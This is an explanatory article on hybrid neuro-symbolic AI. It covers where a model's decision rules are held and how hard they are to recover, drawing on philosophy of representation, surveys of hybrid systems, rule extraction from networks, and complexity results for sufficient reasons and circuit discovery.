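# Implicit and explicit decision-making in hybrid AI: where a model's decision rules are held and whether they can be recovered

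## How a hybrid model decides, and what "implicit" and "explicit" mean

Hybrid AI, which most researchers call neuro-symbolic AI, combines a neural network with something a person can read, such as logical rules, a computer program or a set of named concepts. Researchers combine the two because they have different weaknesses. *Symbols and Neurons*, a July 2026 review by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, describes the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s as transparent. For example, MYCIN, a medical program, could show which rules had led to a diagnosis. But those systems were brittle and coped badly with noisy surroundings. Neural networks handle raw images and text well, but their behaviour comes from millions or even trillions of numbers, and a person learns very little by looking at them.

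The designer of a hybrid hopes to keep the network's ability to learn while regaining readability. How well this works depends on where the decision logic ends up. A model's *decision procedure* is the whole computation from input to output, for every input the model can receive. In a hybrid, this computation runs partly through the network and partly through the readable component, so reading the rules shows part of the procedure. The remaining questions are how large that part is and whether anyone can recover the rest from the network.

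### From image to decision

A neural network consists of many small units, each of which multiplies its inputs by *weights*, adds up the products and passes the total through an *activation function*, usually a simple non-linear curve. The result is the unit's *activation*, which goes on to the units in the next layer. A common activation function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If a ReLU unit has weights of 2 and −1 and receives the inputs 1 and 0.5, the total is 1.5 and so is the activation. If the inputs are 0.2 and 1 instead, the total is −0.6 and the activation is 0.

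Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones. After that, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. A trained network's weights, activation functions and connections between units determine what it can do in general.

In the standard hybrid pipeline, the network predicts a few *concepts*, which are named intermediate variables, and rules turn these into the final decision. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) discusses a driving system in which the network takes a camera image and outputs one number for "red light" and one for "pedestrian". A separate rule, "stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian", then determines what the car does.

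Suppose the two numbers are 0.7 and 0.2, and that they are probabilities of independent events. The chance of a red light and a pedestrian together is then 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The chance of at least one of them is 0.7 + 0.2 − 0.14 = 0.76, and the car stops if 0.76 is above the threshold its engineers chose. Marra and colleagues point out that a generic neural network given 0.7 and 0.2 need not follow this arithmetic. Even if its designers force the output to lie between 0 and 1, the network may combine the two numbers in a way that makes no sense for probabilities. A written rule with a fixed method of calculation avoids this problem.

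The parts of the car's decision sit in different places:

| Part of the decision | Where it sits | Can a person read it there? |
|---|---|---|
| Which concepts exist | The designers' list | Yes |
| What in an image counts as a red light | Weights and activation functions | No |
| How strongly this image suggests a red light | The activation of one output unit | Yes, as a number such as 0.7 |
| How the concepts combine | The rule | Yes |
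| How high the probability must be before the car stops | A threshold in the program | Yes |

Most rows have a "yes", which makes the system look a little better than it is. Judged by the range of inputs each part must handle, nearly all of the work happens in the row with a "no". The rule has only four cases to deal with, because it uses two yes-or-no concepts. The network has to map every possible colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a list of 150,528 numbers, to those two concepts.

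Not every hybrid is built this way. Lee (2025), in *Introducing the Neuroexplicit Models Blog*, distinguishes three kinds: models that receive explicit knowledge only during training, models that join existing neural and explicit components, and architectures that contain both by design. If a network received the stopping rule only during training, for instance as a penalty in the error score that training reduces, it has no explicit rule to check on the road. Lee describes such models as "purely neural at their core" and notes that they do not formally guarantee that they will obey hard constraints.

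### Readable, executed, editable

A rule can be explicit in three ways, which do not always occur together. A person may be able to read it, the system may actually run it, and editing it may change the system's behaviour as the new wording implies.

Suppose an engineer watches a car with a purely neural controller for a month and writes down "stops if there is a red light or a pedestrian". The sentence is readable and may even be correct, but the car does not use it to decide, so deleting "or a pedestrian" would not change how the car drives. Conversely, some hybrids compile their rules into arithmetic circuits before using them. Marra and colleagues warn that such a circuit can be exponentially larger than the knowledge it came from, so what the system runs may be impractical to read, although the original rules can still be inspected.

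Editing a rule is the most demanding test. In the case that Marra and colleagues discuss, the network has learned to represent pedestrians as red lights. Nothing in training discouraged this, because both require the car to stop, and an ordinary car with this fault still stops whenever it should. Engineers then reuse the concepts in an emergency vehicle, which may cross red lights but must still stop for pedestrians. They delete "red light" from the rule. The vehicle follows the edited rule exactly, but fails to stop for pedestrians that its network labels as red lights. The rule was readable and the system ran it, yet the edit did not have the effect its wording implied. Researchers call a solution that gives right answers with wrong meanings a reasoning shortcut.

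In hybrid AI, *explicit logic* is a rule stored as a separate, readable item that the system executes and that a person can inspect and change. *Implicit logic* is a regularity that the model's computation follows but that isn't written anywhere in the model as a separate, readable rule. The emergency vehicle's rule is explicit. The vehicle's criteria for identifying a pedestrian are implicit, and they caused the problem.

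### Kirsh on cost, Dennett on tacit rules

Philosophers of cognitive science were arguing over the words "implicit" and "explicit" well before hybrid AI became an active field. Their debate was about minds and brains, but from early on it included connectionist networks, the forerunners of today's neural networks. On the classical view, which Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn defended, information is explicit in a system if a distinct physical item encodes it through its form, much as a written sentence does.

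Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, shifted attention from form to use, writing that "Explicitness really concerns how quickly information can be accessed, retrieved" (quoted in Steiner, 2005, *Mental Explicitness*). The numeral "7" and the phrase "the cube root of 343" refer to the same number, but a reader gets it immediately from the numeral and must calculate it from the phrase. Kirsh begins with what makes printed words seem explicit: they have a definite place, they keep their meaning when moved, the meaning is determinate, and a reader who knows the language gets it directly. Kirsh then replaces these with conditions on processing. The system must be able to separate a symbol easily from its neighbours and identify it trivially. The symbol must fit within the reader's span of attention, and reading it must take constant time, meaning time that does not grow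 with the size of the problem. The information the symbol explicitly encodes depends on the processes it sets off in constant time. These conditions are strict, and much ordinary prose might fail them, since a long sentence takes longer to read than a short one.

Applied to the car, this makes explicitness relative to a user. The rule can use the number 0.7 under the name "red light" with almost no computation. The same information was already present in the pixels, but extracting it took a large computation. The weights are harder to classify. A network uses them immediately every time it runs, so they might count as explicit if ease of use is the only test. On Steiner's reading, Andy Clark accepts something close to this for knowledge stored in connections, while Kirsh seems to require a distinct physical item as well. Steiner objects that ease of access describes the system's abilities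 and reveals little about what is stored, and that it blurs the difference between information a system could use and information it is using now. Steiner proposes instead that explicit information requires a distinct structure that carries one content at a given time. A single connection weight does not qualify because it helps to store many contents at once. For hybrid AI, one can perhaps leave the dispute unsettled and keep asking for whom, or for which part of the system, the information is easy to use. The network can use the weights easily, but they are almost useless to a person who wants to know why the car stopped.

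Daniel Dennett's essay "Styles of Mental Representation" (1982), as set out in Spitzer's *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence* (2016), distinguishes explicit, implicit and tacit representation, a division that fits the pipeline rather well. An explicit representation is a physical item, stored in the system, that the system can interpret and use. An implicit representation is something that the explicit ones logically imply. For example, a system that stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "all donkeys have ears" implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears. Dennett's example of tacit representation is a pocket calculator, which answers 4 to 2 + 2 without looking up any rule of arithmetic, because its engineers built circuits that behave in accordance with arithmetic. If a calculator instead worked from a stored table of sums, Spitzer counts the table's entries as explicit.

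Dennett uses "implicit" differently from writers on AI, who use it to mean something close to his "tacit". In Dennett's terms, the car explicitly represents its stopping rule. It implicitly represents that if it may drive on, there is no pedestrian, since that follows from the rule. It represents what a red light looks like only tacitly, if at all.

Some philosophers would object to calling mere know-how a "representation". Spitzer defends the word with two tests taken from the philosopher Fred Dretske. The structure must carry information about something, and carrying it must be the structure's function. The calculator's circuits pass both tests, and their function comes from their design. A trained network could pass too, since on Dretske's account learning can also confer a function. But the calculator's engineers started from arithmetic and know which rules the circuits obey. Nobody started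 from a rule for recognising red lights, so anyone who recovers a rule from the network has no original to check it against.

### A survey of 191 systems

In *Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Zhang and Sheng (2024) tried to determine how much of the logic in existing hybrids is explicit, using 191 studies from roughly the preceding decade. For each study, they considered whether a person can read the intermediate representation, which carries the network's output to the logical part, and whether a person can follow how the system reaches its decision. They used these two criteria to define five groups, ranked from low to high explainability.

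| Intermediate representation | Decision logic | Studies | An example from the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit | Implicit | 74 | Predicting missing links in a graph of facts |
| Partly explicit | Partly explicit | 110 | Searching for driving programs built from a small language of operations |
| One of the two fully explicit | (see left) | 3 | Matching names in short texts to entries in a database |
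| Explicit | Explicit | 1 | Playing text-based games by turning each description into logical facts |
| None needed, since network and logic share one representation | Explicit | 3 | Networks whose units act as logical operations |

About 96 per cent of the studies (184 of 191) fall into the two lowest groups. Zhang and Sheng write that in the lowest group, most of the overall decision logic is implicit in the network's weights and activation functions. Some systems in this group have built-in logic, or show the decision indirectly through attention mechanisms or generated rules, but Zhang and Sheng judge that the decision as a whole still lacks an explanation.

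The claim is literally true of the link-prediction system by Lemos and colleagues. The model turns each entity and relation in a graph of facts into a vector, a list of numbers. A graph neural network updates the vectors over several rounds by passing messages between neighbours, and a final small network uses the result to predict a type of relation. The input and output are symbols, but the model computes its decision from weights and vectors, with no rule in between for anyone to read.

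A continual-learning method from the same group is harder to classify. Marconato and colleagues developed the method, called COOL, so that hybrids could learn a series of tasks without losing the earlier ones. One network extracts features from an image, and another turns the features into concepts such as colour, shape or the identity of a handwritten digit. Written knowledge then defines how the concepts relate to each other and to the answer. Zhang and Sheng grant that the reasoning here rests explicitly on mathematical or logical expressions, but they still put the method in the lowest group because the step from features to concepts lies in weights and activation functions, where nobody can inspect it directly.

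That is the same layout as the driving example, so the car would presumably be placed in the lowest group too. This grouping is defensible if "decision logic" covers everything from the pixels onwards. But then the 74 studies mix systems that use no rule when they decide with systems that apply a readable rule to concepts whose meaning is uncertain. Those two kinds of system are very different for someone who wants to inspect or change the rule.

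The boundary with the higher groups is also unclear. The system that matches names to database entries feeds features from deep models into a readable logical network. Zhang and Sheng place it two groups above COOL because they consider its intermediate representation partly explicit. COOL's colours and digits also have names, so they could easily be called partly explicit too. The survey defines its groups in words and has no measurement that would settle such a case, so the five counts rest on Zhang and Sheng's careful judgement. "Most" of the decision logic is likewise their assessment rather than a measured share. They searched Google Scholar and ResearchGate for a few variants of the term "neuro-symbolic", with a final cutoff in February 2024, and say they may have missed some literature.

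In a larger and newer survey, Stan and colleagues reviewed 273 studies published between January 2017 and June 2025 and sorted them by when the symbols come in, without grading them. In 79 studies researchers extract symbolic knowledge from a network, in 71 they inject it during training, and in 123 the architecture itself is hybrid. The hybrid architectures are not necessarily readable, since an architecture can contain symbols and still leave nearly everything to the network. The two surveys agree less than their similar subject suggests, mainly because they address different questions.

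### Interpretable by design, on two conditions

Marra and colleagues view hybrids much more favourably than Zhang and Sheng do. Their position paper came out of a workshop of the French research organisation CNRS in October 2026 and has no experiments of its own. They say people can typically regard neuro-symbolic models as interpretable by design if the complexity of the symbolic reasoning is bounded and the symbols have the same meanings in the neural and symbolic components.

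Modern solvers can reason over millions of variables, which the paper counts among the attractions of symbolic methods. But even if every step of such a computation is logically valid, a record of all the steps would explain nothing to a human reader, so a bound is needed. The car's rule, with two concepts and one "or", is well within any reasonable bound.

Where both conditions hold, every decision must pass through the named symbols, as in the concept bottleneck models that hybrid designers often borrow from. A person can trace which symbols led to which decision. If the car stopped because it mistook a poster for a pedestrian, the person can correct that one concept and see the decision change. According to Marra and colleagues, such an explanation is faithful to the symbolic computation but does not by itself explain how the network arrived at its symbols. For that, they point to separate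 methods, such as searching for *circuits*, which are subsets of a network's components and connections that suffice to reproduce a given behaviour.

Much of the disagreement is about where the explanation should begin. Zhang and Sheng start at the raw input and mark a system down for the steps they cannot see. Marra and colleagues start at the symbols, so on their terms COOL could well pass, provided its concepts mean what their names suggest. That condition fits poorly with the phrase "by design". A designer can guarantee the bound in advance by choosing a short rule, but the car that took pedestrians for red lights also had a sound design on paper. Whether a trained network uses "pedestrian" for pedestrians depends on its weights, and someone has to check it.

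### Fidelity, soundness and completeness

Researchers who try to recover the hidden part as rules mostly use three terms to describe how well they have done. The driving example can illustrate each of them. Suppose a trained car stops exactly when there is a red light or a pedestrian, and its engineers are trying to discover this rule.

*Fidelity* is the share of tested inputs on which an extracted explanation gives the same output as the model. Suppose the engineers extract the rule "stop if there is a red light" and test it on 1,000 images, 50 of which show a pedestrian and no red light. The rule's output differs from the car's on those 50 and matches it on the other 950, so its fidelity is 95 per cent, even though it omits half of the car's logic. On 1,000 images from outside a school, 400 of which show a pedestrian and no red light, its fidelity would be 60 per cent. Fidelity therefore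 depends on which inputs are tested. It also differs from accuracy, which compares outputs with the right answers. A rule that closely copies a model that often decides wrongly has high fidelity and low accuracy.

Extracted rules are *sound* if the model predicts everything they derive, on every possible input. If "stop" is the only thing a rule can derive, then "Stop if there is a red light" is sound, because the car stops in every scene where the rule derives a stop. "Stop if there is a red light, a pedestrian or a cyclist" is unsound, because the car does not stop for a cyclist alone.

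*Completeness* is the converse property that the extracted rules derive everything the model predicts, again on every possible input. The red-light rule is incomplete because it does not derive the car's stop for a lone pedestrian. The rule with the cyclist is complete because it derives every stop the car makes, though it also derives some that the car does not make. Only "stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian" is both sound and complete.

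A test can refute soundness or completeness with a single scene, but it cannot establish either unless it covers every possible input. If none of the 1,000 images shows a cyclist but no red light or pedestrian, the rule that includes the cyclist is wrong about the car but still scores a fidelity of 100 per cent.

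## How weights and activation functions encode a rule

The smallest network that encodes a rule has a single unit. Let *red* be 1 if there is a red light and 0 otherwise, and define *pedestrian* likewise. A *threshold unit* multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results and a constant called the *bias*, and outputs 1 if the total is zero or more and 0 otherwise. With weights of 1 and 1 and a bias of −0.5, the total is −0.5 when neither condition holds, 0.5 when one holds and 1.5 when both do. The unit outputs 1 exactly when there is a red light or a pedestrian, which is the car's stopping rule. With a bias of −1.5, the total is 0.5 when both conditions hold and negative otherwise, so the same unit computes "red light and pedestrian".

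The idea goes back to McCulloch and Pitts (1943), who modelled nerve cells as threshold devices in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* and showed that networks of them can compute logical expressions.

The unit holds the rule "or" only as weights and a bias. The "and" unit has the same weights and differs only in its bias. Different numbers can also encode the same rule. Weights of 0.9 and 3.7 with a bias of −0.4 give totals of −0.4, 0.5, 3.3 and 4.2 for the four possible inputs, and because only the first total is below zero, the rule is again "or". To find the rule, a person has to work out the total for every possible input. That takes a minute for two inputs, but a unit with 20 yes-or-no inputs has 1,048,576 cases.

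Modern networks mostly use ReLU units, which can also act as logic gates. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, build "not x" as ReLU(1 − x), and "and" for n inputs as the ReLU of their sum minus (n − 1). These two gates are enough for any logical formula, since "a or b" means the same as "not (not a and not b)". One can quickly turn any circuit of logic gates into an equivalent ReLU network, and decision trees are no harder to convert. According to *Programming by Rewards* (2020), a three-layer network can reproduce any decision tree exactly, with one first-layer unit for each test in the tree. It is therefore easy to turn a written rule into weights, but difficult to recover the rule from the weights alone.

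### One rule across two units

Suppose the car has two cameras watching the same traffic light, each outputting 1 for red and 0 otherwise, and a fault lamp should come on when exactly one of them outputs 1. No single threshold unit can compute this rule. The bias must be negative to keep the lamp off when both outputs are 0. Each weight plus the bias must be at least zero, so that either camera alone can switch the lamp on. Adding this condition for the two weights shows that their sum plus twice the bias is at least zero. But the lamp must also stay off when both cameras output 1, so the sum of the weights plus the bias must be negative. Adding the negative bias again makes the sum of the weights plus twice the bias negative, which contradicts the earlier result.

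Two ReLU units can compute the exclusive or (XOR) of two binary inputs, a and b. Let h1 = ReLU(a + b) and h2 = ReLU(a + b − 1), and let the output be h1 − 2·h2.

| a | b | h1 | h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The network needs both units to compute "exactly one". The value of h1 is the number of cameras that report red, and h2 is 1 only when both do. The output weight of −2 subtracts twice h2 from h1, which gives 1 only when exactly one camera reports red. If an engineer disables h2, the outputs become 0, 1, 1 and 2, and disabling h1 instead gives 0, 0, 0 and −2. Anyone who inspects the units one at a time will correctly find something like "or" and something like "and", but could miss the rule.

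The weights are not unique either. Multiplying both incoming weights of h1 by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the output the same for every input, because ReLU(10a + 10b) equals 10·ReLU(a + b). Any positive factor works (a unit with a bias needs its bias multiplied too), so infinitely many sets of weights give this one function. The size of a single weight is therefore a poor guide to its importance. After the rescaling, h1 has an outgoing weight of only 0.1 but matters as much as before. Swapping the two units, along with their connections, also changes the list of weights but not the function. A layer of ten units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways.

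A different pair of units also gets the four cases right. ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) has one unit for "a without b" and one for "b without a", and its outputs for the four inputs are again 0, 1, 1 and 0. Rescaling or swapping units cannot turn one network into the other. The networks can also disagree when the inputs are fractions, which matters in a hybrid, where concepts usually arrive as probabilities. For a = 0.7 and b = 0.2, the first network outputs 0.9 and the second outputs 0.5. If the two reports were independent events, the probability of exactly one would be 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. Both networks therefore encode "exactly one" on yes-or-no inputs, but neither extends the rule to the values in between as probability theory would.

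### A network as a list of linear rules

Call a ReLU unit active if its total is above zero and inactive otherwise. Once it is settled which units are active, nothing non-linear remains, and the whole network reduces to a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. The fault lamp's network has two units and so four conceivable patterns, of which three can occur:

- If a + b is 0 or less, both units are inactive and the output is 0.
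- If a + b is above 0 but no more than 1, only h1 is active and the output is a + b.
- If a + b is above 1, both are active and the output is a + b − 2(a + b − 1), which is 2 − a − b.

The fourth pattern, with h2 active and h1 inactive, would need a + b to be above 1 and below 0 at once.

These three lines are the whole network, written as rules. They also form a small decision tree, which tests whether a + b is above 0 and, if so, whether it is above 1. *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) extends this rewriting to networks in general. A ReLU in effect multiplies its total by 1 or 0, so for a given pattern of ones and zeros, all the layers can be multiplied together into a single set of weights that applies directly to the input. The tree tests the first layer's units one after another. The results determine which combined weights to use for testing the second layer, and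 so on to the output. The tree reproduces the network exactly, and the method also covers convolutional networks, the usual kind for images. For smooth activation functions, the equivalence is more theoretical, because the method treats a curve as infinitely many straight pieces, which makes the tree infinitely wide.

On a toy problem, the rewriting is informative. Aytekin trained a network with four hidden units to compute x² from 5,000 examples with x between −2.5 and 2.5. Four units with two states each give a tree with 16 leaves, but many of its branches are impossible. For instance, once the tree has established that x is below −1.16, there is no need to test whether x is below 0.32. Five leaves remain after such branches are removed:

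| Range of x | Formula in that range |
|---|---|
| Below −1.16 | −3.67x − 3.22 |
| −1.16 to 0.11 | −1.00x − 0.12 |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37x − 0.50 |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55x + 0.09 |
| Above 1 | 3.47x − 2.83 |

The boundaries to the left and right of zero don't match, so the network did not learn that x² is symmetrical. It outputs −0.22 for x = 0.1, although no square is negative. Far outside the training range it continues in a straight line, so for x = 10 it outputs about 32 instead of 100. These errors would have been hard to see from the weights alone.

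### Why an exact rewriting may not help

The number of pieces grows quickly with depth. In the fault lamp's network, the output rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as s = a + b goes from 0 to 2, which makes two straight pieces. Suppose a second copy of the two units takes double this output as its input, in place of s. While s goes from 0 to 1, the second copy's input goes from 0 to 2, so the final output rises and falls once. It rises and falls again while s goes from 1 to 2, which makes four pieces. Each further copy doubles the number, so ten copies, with 20 units in total, produce 1,024 pieces. If the same 20 units were in one layer, each could add at most one bend along s, so there would be at most 21 pieces.

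Width is also a problem, because a tree that tests every unit can have up to 2^d leaves, where d is the number of hidden units. Aytekin notes that 64 units in the first layer lead to 2^64 branches, or about 18 quintillion. Many of these will be impossible and others will never come up in the training data, so a pruned tree may be far smaller. But pruning the branches that no training example reached is safe only if the application can treat new inputs that fall there as invalid.

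Even a single branch can be unreadable. The formula at a leaf can have a weight for each of the 150,528 numbers in the car's camera image. Reading one formula at one weight per second would take almost 42 hours, and the word "pedestrian" would not appear in it. The tree is a perfect extraction by the measures of soundness, completeness and fidelity, but by Kirsh's standard of quick access it makes nothing more explicit to a human reader than the weights did.

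Later researchers working on exact conversion largely accept this. In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) give a faster algorithm with fuller proofs. They describe the resulting trees as "possibly too complex to understand" and report that image tasks may still be too large for the method. They mainly use the trees to calculate how much each input contributes to an output, which follows directly from the formula at the leaf. Their figures differed from those of popular tools that estimate contributions from outside, such as LIME and SHAP, and only the tree-based figures were as expected where the right answer was known. They add that "importance" has more than one reasonable meaning, so the comparison may favour their own method.

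A tree can also be built from only the more relevant connections in a network. Seidel and Borghoff (2025), in *Deriving equivalent symbol-based decision models from feedforward neural networks*, run an input through the network, trace which units and inputs contributed to the result, and turn the trace into one path of a tree. They then merge the paths from many inputs. Despite the word "equivalent" in the title, this is a looser relation than Aytekin's, because they keep a connection only if its contribution is "sufficiently relevant" to the unit it feeds, and small contributions can add up. Ten connections that contribute 0.06 each may all look negligible, but together they supply 0.6, enough to push the stop unit past its bias of −0.5. Methods that aim for short rules are explicitly approximate. For example, the 14 rules that Alsowail, Ho and Mackie (2026), in *From MLPs to Logic*, extracted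 from a breast-cancer classifier had an accuracy of 0.89, against 0.94 for the network.

### Sufficient reasons

Most people who ask for an explanation want to know the reason for one decision, such as why a self-driving car just stopped, and don't need the whole decision procedure. One precise form of answer is a *sufficient reason*, a set of input values that fixes the output whatever the other inputs are.

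In a scene with a red light and no pedestrian, "red = 1" is a sufficient reason for stopping, because the stop unit outputs 1 whether *pedestrian* is 0 or 1. "Pedestrian = 0" is not a sufficient reason, because the output then depends on the light. If there is a pedestrian as well as a red light, either value alone is sufficient, so there are two equally good short explanations for the stop. If there is neither, the car drives on, and the only sufficient reason is "red = 0" and "pedestrian = 0" together.

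Barceló and colleagues studied how much computation it takes to answer this and related questions for three kinds of model, all with yes-or-no inputs. A *free binary decision diagram* is a flow chart of yes-or-no tests in which no path tests the same input twice. Decision trees are a special case. A *perceptron* is a single threshold unit. A *multilayer perceptron* is an ordinary network with hidden layers, here made of ReLU units with a threshold at the end.

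The results use standard complexity classes. A problem is in P if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is in NP if a proof of a "yes" answer can be checked in polynomial time, even if finding the proof takes far longer. A problem is in coNP if the same is true of "no" answers, where the proof is a counterexample. Σ₂ᵖ is one level higher and covers questions of the form "is there a choice that works against every response?", while #P covers problems of counting solutions. The "complete" problems of a class are its hardest ones. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for the complete problems of NP, coNP, Σ₂ᵖ or #P, and most researchers believe there are none.

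| Question about one decision | Decision diagram | Perceptron | Multilayer perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs alter the output? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Is this set of input values a sufficient reason? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k values? | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many settings of the rest give a "yes"? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

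The results in the multilayer column follow from the ability of ReLU units to act as logic gates, which lets a network represent any logical formula. The empty set is a sufficient reason for such a network's output of 1 only if the formula is true under every setting of its inputs. Deciding whether a formula is always true is coNP-complete, so a fast method for checking sufficient reasons in any network would also solve that problem. Finding the smallest reason is harder still because each candidate set in the search must itself be checked against every possible setting of the remaining inputs.

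Finding the smallest sufficient reason for a perceptron's output does not require a search through combinations of inputs, because the inputs do not interact. Suppose a unit that slows a car down has weights of 5 for a child near the kerb, 3 for a school sign, 2 for rain and 1 for dusk, and a bias of −6. When all four are present, the unit outputs 1. The smallest sufficient reason can be found by adding inputs in order of weight, heaviest first, and assuming the worst case, in which all the others are absent. The child alone gives 5 − 6 = −1, which is too low for an output of 1. The child and the school sign together give 8 − 6 = 2, so these two values fix the output. No other single input needs to be checked, because the others all have lower weights than the child.

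Finding a smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete for decision diagrams, and even for decision trees, the textbook example of a readable model. The path that an input takes through a tree is always a sufficient reason, but it may be longer than necessary. For example, a tree might test for rain first and then, on both branches, for a red light. Every path then includes the rain test, although the light alone determines the outcome. Finding a smallest sufficient reason is easier for perceptrons than for trees, but counting is harder, so neither kind of model is more interpretable overall.

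Converting a network exactly to a tree does not guarantee the quick answers in this table, for two reasons. First, "polynomial" in the first column means polynomial in the size of the diagram, and the converted tree can be exponentially larger than the network. Second, the diagrams test one input at a time, while a converted tree tests weighted sums of many inputs. Deciding whether any yes-or-no inputs satisfy several such tests together is already NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

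Reducing the number of layers doesn't remove the problem. All the hardness results in the table's last column hold for networks with a small fixed number of layers, and Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, later proved that finding small sufficient reasons is NP-hard with just one hidden layer. Barceló and colleagues still find some effect of depth. They use a finer theory that separates the number of permitted changes from the size of the network, and show that the first question in the table is strictly easier for networks of 6 layers than for networks of 36. The proof assumes that a certain hierarchy of complexity classes does not collapse and that the weights have few digits, and it does not show whether the question is easier for 6 layers than for 7.

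### The cost of finding a circuit

A sufficient reason is stated in terms of a network's inputs. To find which internal units produce a behaviour, researchers search for a circuit. In the simplest version of this search, they set every unit outside the candidate circuit to zero and check whether the remaining units still give the same output.

Even a tiny network can have several correct explanations of how it computes its output. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a toy network with inputs x1 and x2 and six components. One component copies x2, two copy x1, two compute "exactly one of x1, x2", and the last always gives 0. The output is 1 if an odd number of components are 1. The duplicates cancel, so the output always equals x2, and the component that copies x2 is a complete circuit by itself. But one copy of x1 together with one "exactly one"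 component also gives x2 for every input, and that pair stops working if you remove either component. An engineer who found the pair would explain the output correctly, but quite differently from one who found the single component.

The toy network also shows how the usual search method, which removes components one at a time as long as the behaviour persists, can stop too early. If the search reaches the circuit made up of the copy of x2 and both copies of x1, it stops, because removing any one of the three breaks the circuit. Yet removing both copies of x1 together would be harmless.

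Adolfi and colleagues worked out the complexity of many such searches for multilayer perceptrons. Deciding whether a circuit of at most a given size reproduces the network's output for one particular input is NP-complete. Deciding whether one does so for all possible inputs is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Both problems remain intractable for shallow networks, and no efficient algorithm can reliably come close to the smallest circuit under any of the five notions of approximation they considered. They suggest that the difference in difficulty between the two problems partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit matches the network on a test set but fails elsewhere.

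Some weaker questions are tractable. A *quasi-minimal* circuit reproduces the output for a given input and has at least one known unit whose removal breaks it, though other units may be superfluous. One can find such a circuit by putting the units in any order and keeping only the first k. Keeping all of them works and keeping none fails (otherwise there would be nothing to explain), so for some k, the first k units work but the first k − 1 do not. A binary search finds such a k in about ten checks for 1,000 units. It is also tractable to find units that respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another, such as images with and without pedestrians. However, a candidate "pedestrian unit" found this way may still have no effect on the car's decision.

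According to Adolfi and colleagues, common automated methods probably find quasi-minimal circuits, since they run in polynomial time and so are unlikely to solve the harder problems. This would explain why these methods often return something useful but also include unnecessary parts or miss necessary ones.

Hadad and colleagues measured how reliable circuits found from sampled inputs are in small image classifiers. They checked each circuit with a verifier, a program that proves statements about a network for a whole continuous range of inputs, to determine whether the circuit stayed close to the full network under every small change to the images. Only 27.6 per cent of the sampled circuits for traffic signs did, and the figure ranged from 9.5 to 46.5 per cent across the four datasets. Using the verifier during the search raised it to 100 per cent with hardly any increase in circuit size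 (an average of 29.6 components for traffic signs, compared with 28.9), but the search took about 16 minutes per circuit instead of a tenth of a second. The guarantee covers only small changes around chosen images, which is far from every possible input, and today's verifiers cannot yet handle the largest models.

### Additive networks

One response to these results is to choose a network whose decisions take less computation to explain. A *neural additive model* has a separate small network for each input and adds up their outputs. Each input's contribution can follow any curve, but the inputs do not interact before the final sum. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that finds a smallest sufficient reason for such a model's decision, which is a smallest group of inputs that, if held fixed, guarantees the same decision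 under any change to the other inputs within a set distance.

The method resembles the one for a perceptron. For each input, a verifier narrows down how far that input's contribution could move towards the opposite decision, and the algorithm sorts the inputs by the result. A binary search then finds how many of the most influential inputs the algorithm has to keep. The number of verifier calls in this search grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs, so 1,000 inputs need around ten. In an ordinary network, the number of calls can grow exponentially.

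Some explanations of additive models are still hard to compute. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that checking a sufficient reason takes polynomial time if each input has only a few possible values. For neural additive models with continuous inputs, or with discrete inputs over a wide range, the same check is coNP-hard, because finding the lowest output of even one of the small networks can be hard. The 2026 algorithm is consistent with this result because it leaves that work to the verifier, which handles one small network at a time to keep it manageable.

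An additive classifier also cannot express some rules, such as "exactly one of a, b". The argument that ruled out a single threshold unit for the fault lamp still applies when arbitrary curves replace the weights. The classifier can compute "red light or pedestrian", but an engineer who needs the two conditions to interact in more complicated ways has to supply the interaction as an extra input or use a different model.

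### What worst-case results say about one model

If P and NP differ, as most researchers believe, no algorithm can quickly find smallest sufficient reasons or smallest circuits for every network, and a vendor who promises to do so for any model is promising too much. The theorems describe how the computation needed grows over an infinite family of networks, including ones built to encode difficult formulas. They do not show that the task is hard for a particular trained network. The fault lamp's network belongs to a "hard" class, yet a person can answer any question about it by checking four inputs. Barceló and colleagues list the focus on worst cases as a limitation. An NP-complete problem may also be manageable in practice, because engineers can translate it into a logical formula and run a satisfiability solver, a program that handles many large formulas well.

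*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) shows how a model's structure can make a check feasible even though it is hard in general. Checking whether one can remove a single input without ever changing a system's decisions is coNP-complete in general, but Simas did it for a digit classifier with 16 image blocks. Each block takes one of four values, which gives about 4.3 billion possible inputs. The classifier was a decision tree, and each of its leaves covers a box of input values with a single prediction, so comparing pairs of boxes is enough to find any conflict without going through the inputs. Eleven blocks were enough to preserve every prediction on the 510 distinct test inputs, but 15 were necessary over all possible inputs. For each of the four additional blocks, Simas gives a pair of inputs that proves the block is needed.

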